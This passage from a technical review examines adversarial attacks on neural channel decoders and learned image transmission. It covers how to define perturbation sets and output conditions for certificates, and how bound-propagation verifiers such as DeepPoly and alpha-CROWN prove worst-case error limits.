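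The result for the fixed disturbance is even harder to explain. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a fixed shift of length r can raise a decoder's failure rate from Q(t) to at most Q(t − r/σ), however badly the decoder is designed. The worst case occurs when all the decoder's failures lie beyond a flat boundary and the shift points straight at it. Here σ is 0.51, and the failure rate without the shift is one in 50,000, or Q(4.11). A shift of 0.0078 could raise this rate by at most 7%, and a shift of 0.25 could raise it to at most about one in 6,700. Lei and colleagues report a rate of one in 640, which is above both limits.

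So either the disturbances were larger than stated, or the error rates with and without them were measured under different conditions. The limit on fixed shifts doesn't apply to the tailored attack, because its attacker can adapt to the noise in each frame. But if the disturbances were larger than stated in all the attacks on neural decoders, the fall from 50,000 to 26 would also overstate how fragile these decoders are. The ranking of attacks on the same neural decoder is more reliable than the comparison with belief propagation.

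### Attacks aimed at belief propagation

Belief propagation can be attacked directly, but a failed attack is little evidence that it is robust. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) attacked a 5G receiver in which a neural network processes the signal and belief propagation then decodes the LDPC code. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the decoder's error changes with each received value. Against this receiver, these attacks did hardly more harm than Gaussian noise of the same power.

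The receiver only appeared robust to the standard attack, because the gradient shrank by more than four orders of magnitude over ten iterations of belief propagation and left the search with almost no gradient to follow. Saini and colleagues changed the search objective, and at low disturbance power the new attacks caused up to 1,000 times as many block errors as the standard one.

Coding theorists have also studied worst-case noise for classical decoders, which they call "instantons". Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues (2009), in *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes*, describe methods for finding these patterns, the most probable noise that makes a decoder fail. They wanted to explain error floors, where the error rate of an LDPC code stops falling quickly as the SNR rises. Shorter Gaussian noise vectors are always more probable than longer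 ones, so the most probable noise pattern that causes a failure is also the shortest. *The error-floor of LDPC codes in the Laplacian channel* describes the search as minimising the distance from zero noise to the edge of the region where decoding fails. An attacker who wants to make the decoder fail with as little power as possible has to solve the same problem.

That research shows that belief propagation can fail on disturbances much smaller than a code's minimum distance would allow a decoder to correct. *Instanton analysis of Low-Density-Parity-Check codes in the error-floor regime* examines a 155-bit LDPC code with a minimum distance of 20. With BPSK, a nearest-codeword decoder would correct every disturbance shorter than √20, or about 4.5. The most damaging noise led belief propagation to a pseudo-codeword, a false solution that the algorithm can settle on even though it isn't a codeword.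 For a 672-bit code, the most damaging noise led to a genuine codeword.

### DeepJSCC against a classical link

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepJSCC with classical links and attacked the classical side directly, using the structure of the LDPC code to find the bits whose corruption was most likely to make belief propagation fail. They attacked DeepJSCC with a gradient search. In both cases, the attacker knew the whole system and the received signal, and looked for the least power that would push the output error to a chosen target.

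For 32-by-32 colour images sent in 768 symbols at an SNR of 12 dB, the target was a PSNR of 15 dB. DeepJSCC needed an attack power of about 0.11 to reach it. The classical link, which combined the BPG image format with a high-rate LDPC code, needed about 0.0075, so DeepJSCC withstood about 14 times as much power. For channel feedback at 10 dB, the powers were 0.5 and 0.031, a ratio of 16. (Zhang and colleagues define attack power as a total over the block. But a total of 0.0075 is less than a sixtieth of the energy needed to flip one noiseless bit, so the figures are presumably averages per symbol.)

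A successful attack shows only that a certain amount of power is enough. A better search might succeed with less power against either the learned or the classical system, so the ratio of 14 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true ratio. Zhang and colleagues ran a second attack on the classical link, using reinforcement learning, that needed a power of 0.022. With that attack alone, the ratio would have been 5 instead of 14.

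The choice of target also favours DeepJSCC. A PSNR of 15 dB means a typical error of 0.18 per pixel, which is a very poor image. A stricter quality requirement would greatly reduce the power an attacker needs against DeepJSCC, but would hardly change it for a classical link, where the image quality drops below any such target as soon as decoding fails. Suppose DeepJSCC's image has a PSNR of 30 dB without an attack, and the error grows in proportion to the amplitude of the disturbance. Reducing the PSNR to 25 dB would then take about 35 times less power than reducing it to 15 dB. A receiver that needs 25 dB could find DeepJSCC easier to disturb than the classical link.

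Another problem with the channel-feedback test is that Zhang and colleagues say both systems used the same bandwidth, but their figures don't match. DeepJSCC sent 256 symbols. The classical system kept 256 coefficients at 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits, which would need about 615 symbols even at the highest data rate they list.

### A lower bound on attack power

Attacks can only show that a given power is sufficient, so a guarantee needs a bound from the other direction. Zhang and colleagues derive one from the decoder's Lipschitz constant. Let x be the original image, r the received signal without an attack, s the attacker's disturbance and g the decoder, with Lipschitz constant G. Let D0 be the squared error ‖g(r) − x‖² without the attack, and D1 the squared error ‖g(r + s) − x‖² with it. By the triangle inequality,

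‖g(r + s) − x‖ ≤ ‖g(r + s) − g(r)‖ + ‖g(r) − x‖.

The first term on the right is at most G‖s‖, by the definition of G, and the second is √D0. So √D1 ≤ G‖s‖ + √D0. If D1 is larger than D0, rearranging and squaring gives

‖s‖² ≥ (√D1 − √D0)² / G².

Zhang and colleagues derive this result using a linear approximation of the decoder around r, which would limit the result to small disturbances. The triangle inequality gives the bound without this approximation, so it holds for disturbances of any size. It also holds for averages over many images if D0, D1 and ‖s‖² are replaced by their averages.

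The bound is more useful when G is small. At a PSNR of 15 dB, the squared error summed over the image's 3,072 colour values is about 97, so √D1 is 9.9. If the PSNR without an attack is 30 dB, √D0 is 1.75. With G = 1, the attacker needs a total of at least 66, or 0.086 per symbol, which is close to the 0.11 used in the attack on DeepJSCC. With G = 10, the guaranteed minimum is 0.00086 per symbol. The minimum exceeds the 0.0075 that was enough against the classical link only if G is below about 3.4.

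### Errors in the rest of the argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that DeepJSCC must have a small G because it learns to work on noisy channels. They claim that the average error without an attack satisfies D0 ≤ Nσ²G², where N is the number of symbols and σ² is the noise power per symbol. An accurate decoder would then also be robust.

This inequality leaves out the error that remains on a noiseless channel. Its proof includes that error as a separate term but drops it in the last step. DeepJSCC does have such an error, because it represents 3,072 numbers with 768 symbols and cannot reproduce every image exactly. For example, a decoder that always outputs the same grey image has a G of zero because its output never changes, so the inequality implies that it makes no error. But if the pixels of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 around that grey, the decoder's PSNR is 12 dB, which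 is below the 15 dB target even without an attack.

A low average error does not ensure that G is small either. Training with noise penalises average sensitivity over all directions in which noise can move the signal, whereas G depends on the worst direction at the worst possible received signal. Suppose a decoder magnifies changes fivefold in one direction out of 768. At 12 dB, noise in that direction adds 1.6 to the total squared error, which alone would still allow a PSNR of 33 dB. An average PSNR of 30 dB is thus compatible with G = 5, for which the bound guarantees only 0.0034 per symbol, less than half the power that broke the classical link. Some researchers therefore train decoders explicitly for a small Lipschitz constant.

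Zhang and colleagues then combine their two inequalities into a bound for a target error D*:

‖s‖² ≥ (√D*/G − √(Nσ²))².

A negative bracket is meaningless, but squaring it gives a positive number. In the image example, this happens for every G above 1.4. As G grows without limit, the formula approaches Nσ², or 0.063 per symbol, which implies that an attacker would need eight times as much power against an infinitely erratic decoder as against the classical link. The correct minimum power in all these cases is zero. A valid version replaces √D* with √D* − √E, where E is the average error on a noiseless channel, and is set to zero whenever the bracket is negative.

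The final step compares this lower bound for DeepJSCC with an upper bound for the classical link. To get the upper bound, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much Gaussian jamming would leave the channel with too little capacity for the classical link to keep its error below D*. But Shannon's limit applies to every encoder and decoder, including DeepJSCC, so the same jamming would also push DeepJSCC's error to D*. A correct lower bound for DeepJSCC therefore cannot exceed this upper bound, and comparing the two cannot prove that DeepJSCC is harder to disturb.

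The case for DeepJSCC's robustness thus rests on the experiments. The proposed mechanism is plausible because noisy training discourages sensitivity on average, but the mathematics doesn't establish how strong the effect is in the worst case.

### Why the studies disagree

Both findings can be correct, and they disagree partly because the systems produce different kinds of output. A bit decoder's output jumps between codewords, and a tiny disturbance is enough to change it near those jumps, so a neural bit decoder can be fragile even if it was trained with plenty of noise. DeepJSCC outputs an image, which can change gradually, and Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the image had become very poor.

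A gradual output may no longer be an advantage when a classifier acts on the image, because the classifier's label can still change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues measured errors in images and channel matrices, not in labels, so their ratios don't apply to semantic communication with a classifier at the receiver.

The rest of the difference comes from how the researchers tested the classical decoders. Sadeghi and Larsson, Dong and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues exposed classical decoders to disturbances designed for neural networks, and the classical decoders changed little. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for the LDPC code itself, and the classical link failed at low power. A fair test of CrossMPT against a classical decoder would use the same code and disturbance size for both, and would search separately for disturbances that affect each one. None of these studies made that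 comparison.

These comparisons all concern interference on the channel, but an attacker might instead alter the image before transmission. In simulations, *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) found that an undefended DeepJSCC system remained vulnerable to altered source images even at high SNRs, where channel noise has little effect. Training on altered images helped substantially against that attack, but gave only limited protection when the attacker disturbed the transmitted symbols.

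## Writing the channel and the tolerated error as a property to prove

An engineer chooses the two parts of a worst-case certificate, the perturbation set and the output condition, before the verifier runs. A poor choice of either makes a correct proof useless. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, every decoder has a mean absolute error of at most 1, so proving that limit gives no information about the decoder. A proof of a strict limit is also useless if the perturbation set contains only disturbances far weaker than the noise on a real link.

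### Cutting off Gaussian noise

Because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, engineers cut it off at κ standard deviations. In their DeepJSCC study, Le and colleagues scale the symbols to an average power of 1, so the noise on each real axis has standard deviation

σ = √(1/(2·10^(SNR/10))),

with the SNR in dB. The 2 appears because the noise power divides equally between the real and imaginary parts of a symbol. This gives a σ of 0.22 at 10 dB, 0.071 at 20 dB and 0.022 at 30 dB. Le and colleagues set κ to 3, so the received value on each axis may lie up to 3σ either side of the transmitted one. These intervals together form a box.

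A Gaussian variable lies within 3σ of its mean 99.73% of the time. But 256 complex symbols have 512 axes, and the certificate applies only if the noise on all of them stays within the limit. For independent noise, the probability of this is 0.9973^512, or about 25%. The proof doesn't cover the other three quarters of transmissions, though the decoder may still handle them well, since slightly exceeding the limit on one axis seldom does much harm.

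To cover 99% of transmissions, each axis must stay within its limit with probability 0.99^(1/512), or 99.998%, which requires a κ of about 4.27. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes that Le and colleagues tested in their two studies.

| Real axes | Transmissions inside a 3σ box | κ for 99% of transmissions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96% | 3.42 |
| 64 | 84% | 3.78 |
| 384 | 35% | 4.20 |
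| 512 | 25% | 4.27 |

Higher coverage requires little extra width. With 512 axes, a κ of 6 leaves out only about one transmission in a million. Widening the box from 3σ to 4.27σ has the same effect as lowering the SNR by 3.1 dB, so a certificate for the 3σ box at 20 dB also covers 99% of transmissions at 23.1 dB.

### Phase errors

On a fading channel, the perturbation set must also allow for the residual phase error. If this is at most δ, a symbol s can move along a circle of radius |s|, and the furthest it can get from its starting point is the length of the chord, 2 sin(δ/2)|s|. Le and colleagues add the noise to get the half-width of the box for each symbol:

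r = 2 sin(δ/2)|s| + κσ

For a symbol of magnitude 1 and a δ of 10°, the phase part is 0.174. The noise part, with κ = 3, is 0.67 at 10 dB and 0.067 at 30 dB. Raising the SNR shrinks only the noise part, which is smaller than the phase part above about 22 dB. Beyond that point, a more accurate channel estimate helps the certificate more than a stronger signal does.

This box is much larger than necessary because it includes signals in which one symbol rotates by 10° and the next by −10°, whereas slow fading rotates all 256 symbols by the same angle. Le and colleagues therefore give a second description, in which the rotation h is an input to the verifier and multiplies every symbol. The real part of h lies between cos δ and 1, and the imaginary part between −sin δ and sin δ. Two numbers then describe the phase uncertainty, however many symbols are transmitted.

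The smaller set covers fewer faults. If the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators run at slightly different frequencies, the rotation grows from one symbol to the next. The per-symbol box covers this drift as long as no symbol rotates by more than δ, but the shared rotation does not cover it. Both descriptions assume that the receiver has corrected the signal's amplitude exactly.

### Boxes and energy balls

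An energy ball limits the total length of the disturbance instead of its size on each axis. With 512 axes, Gaussian noise has a typical length of 22.6σ, and 99% of noise vectors are shorter than 24.3σ. A ball of that radius and a box of half-width 4.27σ each cover 99% of transmissions, but they contain different signals. The corners of the box are 97σ from the centre, where the disturbance has nearly 16 times the energy that the ball allows. The ball allows a disturbance of up to 24.3σ on a single axis, so a short burst of interference can lie inside the ball and outside the box.

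Engineers already measure an equivalent of the ball's radius, the error vector magnitude (EVM), which is the root-mean-square error of the received symbols as a share of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude. For 256 symbols of average power 1, an EVM of 10% corresponds to a ball of radius 1.6. In their survey of secure semantic communication, Zhang and colleagues recommend defining perturbation sets by SNR ranges or EVM limits, because abstract limits don't reflect how real wireless signals degrade.

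For decoders that output bits, the shape of the perturbation set can determine whether a certificate is possible. Suppose a transmitter uses BPSK with symbols ±1, and the perturbation set is a box around the clean codeword. If the half-width is 1 or more, the noise can push every symbol to zero, so no decoder can tell which codeword the transmitter sent, and certification is impossible. If the half-width is below 1, no symbol changes sign, so the receiver could read the bits correctly without an error-correcting code.

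A ball reflects the code's error correction better than a box does. For the (7,4) Hamming code at an SNR of 6 dB, σ is 0.5, and the largest possible box covers 72% of blocks. The ball of radius √3, in which nearest-codeword decoding always succeeds, covers 90%.

### Attackers limited by power or detectability

For deliberate interference, the limit has to come from what the attacker can do, because there is no noise distribution to truncate. Saini and colleagues limit the disturbance's energy with a ball of radius ε, where ε² = N·10^(PSR/10), N is the number of complex values at the receiver, and PSR is the ratio of disturbance power to signal power in dB. Their receiver has two antennas and N is 3,584, so a PSR of −20 dB gives an ε of 6. The attacker can spread the disturbance across many values or put it all on one, where it would be six times as large as a typical symbol.

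Saini and colleagues disturb the received values directly and acknowledge that this is an abstraction. A real jammer's signal reaches the receiver through its own channel. A jammer with one antenna can choose only 1,792 values, and its channel to the two receiving antennas determines what arrives at each. Some attacks in the ball are therefore physically impossible. This matters less for certificates than for attacks, because a proof for the whole ball also covers the part the jammer can reach. But the proof may fail for a decoder that is safe in practice.

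An attacker's knowledge also matters in classical theory. Lei and colleagues point to the arbitrarily varying channel, a model in which an adversary controls how the channel behaves. In related models, an attacker may be oblivious, not knowing the transmitted codeword, or causal, knowing only the symbols sent so far. A perturbation set cannot represent what the attacker knows, so a certificate is stricter than necessary against an oblivious attacker.

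In their study of semantic communication, Le and colleagues assume that an attacker also wants to avoid detection. They limit the power of the disturbance on each transmitted feature, so the allowed disturbances form a box. At their −5 dB setting, the disturbance on a feature can reach 56% of the features' root-mean-square size. They also want the disturbance to pass for ordinary Gaussian noise. This requirement doesn't rule out any single disturbance, because Gaussian noise can take any value and only the pattern over many disturbances can look suspicious.

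Le and colleagues train a neural network to generate disturbances that a detector classifies as Gaussian noise. They then calculate limits on the network's outputs and use them to define the perturbation set. The proof covers every disturbance within those limits, but a differently trained attacker could produce disturbances outside them that also avoid detection.

### Covering a range of channel conditions

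A perturbation set can cover some distribution shift. Because σ falls as the SNR rises, the box for 20 dB contains the box for every higher SNR, so a proof at 20 dB also holds at higher SNRs if the decoder stays the same. Likewise, a proof for phase errors up to 10° covers all smaller ones. These proofs hold however the SNR and phase vary within these ranges, and they don't require knowing how likely each value is.

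The SNR range has to include deep fades. Under Rayleigh fading, the received power is more than 10 dB below its average 9.5% of the time. On a link with an average SNR of 30 dB, a certificate for 20 dB and above would not apply to about one packet in ten. Limits taken from measurements again raise the problem of joint coverage. In their radio tests, Le and colleagues set δ to the 99th percentile of the phase errors on individual tones. If the errors on 256 tones were independent, only 8% of transmissions would have every tone within the limit.

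Many channel changes involve something other than SNR or phase. *A Survey on Robust Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* (2026) lists mobility, fading, interference and hardware impairments as reasons real channels differ from the training model. Another transmitter might interfere strongly with only a few symbols, or an overloaded amplifier might clip the largest ones. Either could push symbols outside the box while the average SNR looked normal.

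It is hard to predict which of these changes a network will tolerate. *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (2025) trained a neural receiver on some of 18 simulated channel types, then tested it on all 18. The receiver did well on an unfamiliar type that resembled the training channels but failed on one that didn't. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) found that researchers typically evaluate neural receivers within their training distribution instead. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) contrasts neural receivers with classical ones, whose performance engineers can analyse for a specified channel model. An alternative is to limit the distance between the old and new noise distributions, which leads to guarantees about average error.

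A change in the messages causes a different problem, because the perturbation set surrounds the latent symbols of one image. A proof for one picture of a traffic light doesn't apply to the next. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) studies systems that receive a different kind of image in use than in training. No range of SNRs or phase errors covers this shift, because the shift moves the centre of the set. Le and colleagues' semantic study includes one limited kind of image change by letting the verifier vary how blurred the original is.

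### Unchanged labels and correct bits

When a classifier acts on the decoded image, the simplest output condition is that its label stays the same. This takes one inequality for each wrong class, so two for the traffic light's wrong colours and nine for a classifier with ten classes.

The condition must also specify which label is right. Le and colleagues require the label after transmission to match the classifier's label for the original image. Their classifiers are right on about 88% of pictures of clothing and 80% of photographs of objects, so for some images the condition could require a wrong label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, warns that if a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Requiring the true label avoids this, but engineers know the true label only for test images.

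A proof that the classifier labels a decoded image correctly doesn't guarantee that the image looks good. Le and colleagues show decoded images with heavy visible distortion that the classifier provably still labels correctly. Such a proof may be enough for a car that only needs the colour of a traffic light, but not for a person who looks at the image later.

For a decoder that outputs bits, the usual condition to prove is that the block contains no errors. This takes one inequality per bit, so a 49-bit code needs 49. *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (Shen and Li, 2025) applies interval analysis to neural channel decoders under attacks within a stated power range. Interval analysis tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity.

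ECCT and CrossMPT are harder to verify because their input includes the syndrome, which jumps when a symbol changes sign. If the perturbation set allows 20 symbols to change sign, the verifier has to cover the syndromes of about a million sign combinations.

### Mean absolute error and image quality

Engineers usually report PSNR for decoders that output images. But PSNR involves squares and a logarithm, and verifiers based on bound propagation work best with sums and simple piecewise-linear functions. Le and colleagues therefore limit the mean absolute error instead. The absolute value of an error r equals max(r, 0) + max(−r, 0), and the verifier already handles both parts. They compare the decoded image with the original, so the error also includes detail that the encoder lost.

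The price is a weak guarantee of PSNR. Suppose an image has n pixel values between 0 and 1, with absolute errors e₁ to eₙ and a mean absolute error of m. No error exceeds 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger, and the mean squared error is at most m. The mean of the squares is also at least the square of the mean, so the mean squared error is at least m². Therefore

−10 log₁₀ m ≤ PSNR ≤ −20 log₁₀ m.

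The largest limit on mean absolute error that Le and colleagues certified for their radio tests was 0.128. An image with exactly this error has a PSNR of at most 17.9 dB, when every value is off by 0.128, and at least 8.9 dB, when 12.8% of the values are off by 1 and the rest are perfect. The certificate therefore guarantees only 8.9 dB, although the actual image may be much better. In the attack experiments on DeepJSCC, an attack counted as successful when it reduced the PSNR to 15 dB. Guaranteeing 20 dB from the mean absolute error alone would require a limit of 0.01.

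Le and colleagues also counted how many cases they could certify at error limits from 0.25 to 0.40. These limits are so loose that a certificate doesn't establish that the decoder uses the received signal. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a decoder that ignores the signal and always outputs mid-grey has an error of 0.25.

Even a strict limit on the average error can miss a small detail, as in the earlier example where a red lamp turned green with an error of only 0.0026. An engineer could instead limit the error over the lamp's pixels alone. This is just as easy to write as a property, but someone has to mark the important pixels in every image.

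### Preserved meaning

The ideal output condition for semantic communication is that the receiver gets the right meaning, but there is no agreed formula for this. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) explain in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* that success depends on the application, because a car needs correct decisions while a video call needs good perceptual quality. Many sentences or images can also express the same meaning, so there is no single right answer to compare the receiver's output with, as there is for bits.

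A test based on word overlap can accept a wrong message and reject a right one. Suppose the sender transmits "the light is red" and the test requires at least 50% overlap. The output "the light is green" passes because it shares three of its four words with the original, although its meaning is wrong. The output "the signal shows stop" has the right meaning but fails because it shares only one word.

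Newer scores compare sentences or images using the internal representations of a neural network. An engineer could add that network to the chain and verify a minimum score, but the proof would be only as meaningful as the score. Tavakolian and colleagues note that different scores can rate the same output differently, and that a score can change when someone updates its underlying model. Other common measures, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, compare whole collections of images and so cannot serve as a condition on one transmission.

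*Semantic Communications* (2026) recommends that researchers tie their measures to outcomes at the receiver and state whose interpretation of meaning they measure. In practice, this favours narrow conditions such as "the label is red". A verifier can check such a condition, but it covers only one use of the message.

### Obstacles to a proof

Even when the channel and the tolerated error have been written down, the property may be too hard to prove. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) notes that certified defences typically support only small disturbances and have limited use on changing wireless channels.

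Part of the difficulty is computational. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a proof that complete verification of networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) is NP-complete, so no known method settles every case quickly. In their semantic study, Le and colleagues ran one complete verifier on 300 properties for each latent size. It proved 150 of them with 16 latent numbers but only one with 64. Counterexamples fell only from 105 to 94, and the remaining properties timed out. The result shows that larger systems are harder to verify, but not that they are less safe.

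Incomplete verifiers are faster, but their bounds can be too loose to use. For Le and colleagues' 256-symbol DeepJSCC decoder, ordinary training left the upper bound on the mean absolute error above 1, which exceeds the largest possible error. Better training can help, but *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it cannot always solve the problem for interval analysis. For one data set of three points on a line, interval analysis cannot fully prove any feed-forward ReLU network robust.

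A proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one in the receiver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on a network's exact output don't necessarily hold for its floating-point output. They found this gap in every leading verifier they knew of. The rounding differences that corrupt learned video codecs could therefore affect whether a certificate holds.

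Finally, links adapt while they operate. Zhang and colleagues point out that retransmission, changes of data rate and fallback modes complicate a fixed certificate. If a receiver averages two copies of a signal with independent noise, σ falls by a factor of √2 and the old proof still holds. But if the transmitter switches to a different encoder, the link needs a new proof.

Le and colleagues suggest that a receiver could renew its certificate whenever its channel estimate changes, since their faster method takes about 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. At 1,000 blocks per second, 100 blocks would arrive in that time. A more basic problem is that their property contains the original image and its latent symbols, which the receiver doesn't have, so it could renew certificates only for stored reference images.

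Zhang and colleagues propose lookup tables that show whether a certificate is valid under the measured conditions and what to do if it isn't. These tables could be short, because a proof for 20 dB and 5° also covers 23 dB and 4°.

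## Bounding a decoder's worst error layer by layer

Bound propagation is the usual way to prove a worst-case limit on a large network's output. It starts from the perturbation set and works through the network one layer at a time, calculating for each neuron a range that contains every value the neuron can take. The range at the output bounds the decoder's error. These ranges are often much wider than necessary, and the methods differ mainly in how much excess width they add.

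### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The largest possible y is 2. If both brackets are positive, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that bracket, which is also at most 2. A verifier can't check every case this way in a large network, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases.

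The alternative that needs the least computation uses intervals. Each bracket lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound is correct but twice the true maximum. y cannot reach 4 because x₂ would have to be 1 in the first bracket and −1 in the second.

Linear relaxation gives a better bound by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

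y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels, which the interval calculation could not account for. The remaining excess of 1 arises because each line lies above its ReLU except at the two ends.

### Interval propagation

In a real decoder, each layer first computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

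l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The negative weights use the opposite end of the range because they make the output largest when the input is smallest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends.

Wang, Pei and colleagues used interval arithmetic in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) to avoid the slow logic solvers of earlier verifiers. They also kept some ranges as formulas in terms of the inputs, to reduce the kind of overestimate seen in the example.

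*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* attributes most of this overestimate to the "dependency problem", in which the method combines values that can't occur together. The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a layer turns the pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying this layer twice returns the original pair, so ten such layers change nothing. But each layer widens the intervals by a factor of √2, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide.

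In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that a network can adapt to make them tight if training penalises loose bounds.

### Intervals applied to channel decoders

Shen and Li applied interval analysis to neural channel decoders and propose using the verified upper bound to measure how well a decoder resists attack. Unlike the result of an attack, this bound doesn't depend on how hard someone searched for a harmful disturbance.

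The (7,4) Hamming code shows how loose interval bounds can be on such a task. A nearest-codeword decoder for BPSK can score each codeword by summing the products of its symbols and the received ones, then pick the one with the highest score. Without noise, the transmitted codeword scores 7 and a codeword that differs from it in three places scores 1. If a disturbance can move each received symbol by up to r, the first score can fall to 7 − 7r and the second can rise to 1 + 7r. Bounding each score with its own interval therefore proves correct decoding only for r below 3/7, or about 0.43.

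The true limit on r is 1, because four of the seven symbols affect both scores equally and cancel in the difference, which is at least 6(1 − r). Separate intervals certify only 18% of the disturbance power that this decoder can tolerate on each symbol. A verifier should therefore bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately. The same applies to a classifier's scores for two classes, such as red and green.

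A verified upper bound also reflects both the decoder's sensitivity and the looseness of the method. The two-neuron network has an interval bound of 4 and a true maximum of 2, while for a network that outputs 3x₁ both are 3. Ranking the two by their interval bounds would wrongly rate the two-neuron network as more sensitive. Verified bounds are safest for comparing decoders when the bounds are known to be nearly tight, or for checking one decoder against a fixed requirement.

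### DeepPoly

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which applies linear relaxation to whole networks. The two-neuron network is the start of its worked example. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as still one of the most widely used certifiers.

DeepPoly first needs a range [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and needs no approximation. If the range includes both signs, the neuron is unstable, and DeepPoly encloses the ReLU between two lines:

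αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

For example, if z lies between l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. Keeping the lower lines for both α = 0 and α = 1 would be more accurate, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of neurons. DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. It sets α to 0 if u is at most −l and to 1 otherwise, so here α is 1.

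The next step is back-substitution. To bound the largest value of a neuron in a later layer, DeepPoly writes that neuron as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Dependencies such as the two copies of x₂ can cancel in the process.

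The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over the perturbation set has a simple formula. Let A be its coefficients, b its constant term and x₀ the centre of the set. The maximum is

- A·x₀ + b + r Σ|Aᵢ| for a box of half-width r
- A·x₀ + b + ε √(ΣAᵢ²) for an energy ball of radius ε.

With coefficients 3 and 4, a box adds 7r and a ball adds 5ε. DeepPoly finds the minimum the same way and uses the minimum and maximum as the range for the next ReLU. A loose range in an early layer therefore makes the lines in later layers looser.

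Linear relaxation suits the mean absolute error particularly well. The absolute value of a pixel's error e is ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e). If e lies between −0.2 and 0.2, interval arithmetic bounds each term by 0.2 and their sum by 0.4. Linear relaxation bounds the terms from above by the lines 0.5e + 0.1 and −0.5e + 0.1, which sum to 0.2, the largest possible absolute error.

Bounding the difference between two scores can also prove more than bounding each score separately. In Singh and colleagues' example, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first output is larger. DeepPoly proves it by subtracting the second output from the first before back-substituting, which shows that the difference is at least 1.

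### α-CROWN

DeepPoly chooses the slope of each ReLU's lower line from that neuron alone, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Consider g = x − 2ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, which has a true maximum of 0. Because the ReLU has a negative weight, replacing it with its lower line αx gives an upper bound on g of (1 − 2α)x. DeepPoly allows only α = 0 or α = 1, and either choice gives a maximum of 1, while α = 1/2 gives the true maximum of 0.

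α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat every α as an adjustable number and improve the final bound by gradient descent, the same kind of search that trains neural networks. After each step, they reset any slope outside the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the certificate false.

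Changing the slopes also tightens the ranges in the middle of the network, which improves the lines for later neurons. α-CROWN can therefore produce tighter bounds than linear programming (a standard optimisation method) that keeps both lower lines but uses fixed ranges. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN can also be ten to a hundred times faster.

The gain depends on the network. In the first example, α-CROWN can't improve the bound of 3, because only upper lines contribute to it. Le and colleagues found that α-CROWN certified no more cases than DeepPoly for a DeepJSCC decoder.

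Bound propagation is nevertheless the basis of the strongest general verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular benchmarks, using computers of equal cost. According to Le and colleagues, tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition of the competition.

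### What an "unknown" verdict means

A bound-propagation verifier certifies a property if its upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise it usually returns "unknown", which may mean that the decoder is unsafe or that the bound is too loose. In the two-neuron example, DeepPoly computes a bound of 3, so it would return "unknown" for both the true property y ≤ 2.5 and the false property y ≤ 1.5.

The second property is false, because setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 gives a y of 2, which is above 1.5. A verifier can prove the first property by splitting the problem into four cases according to the signs of the two brackets. In these cases, y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, none of which exceeds 2.

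Complete verifiers automate this splitting and use fast bounds to discard most cases early, but they can still run out of time. On the hardest group of properties for one small image classifier, the complete verifier from Xu and colleagues left 13% undecided after spending an hour on each.

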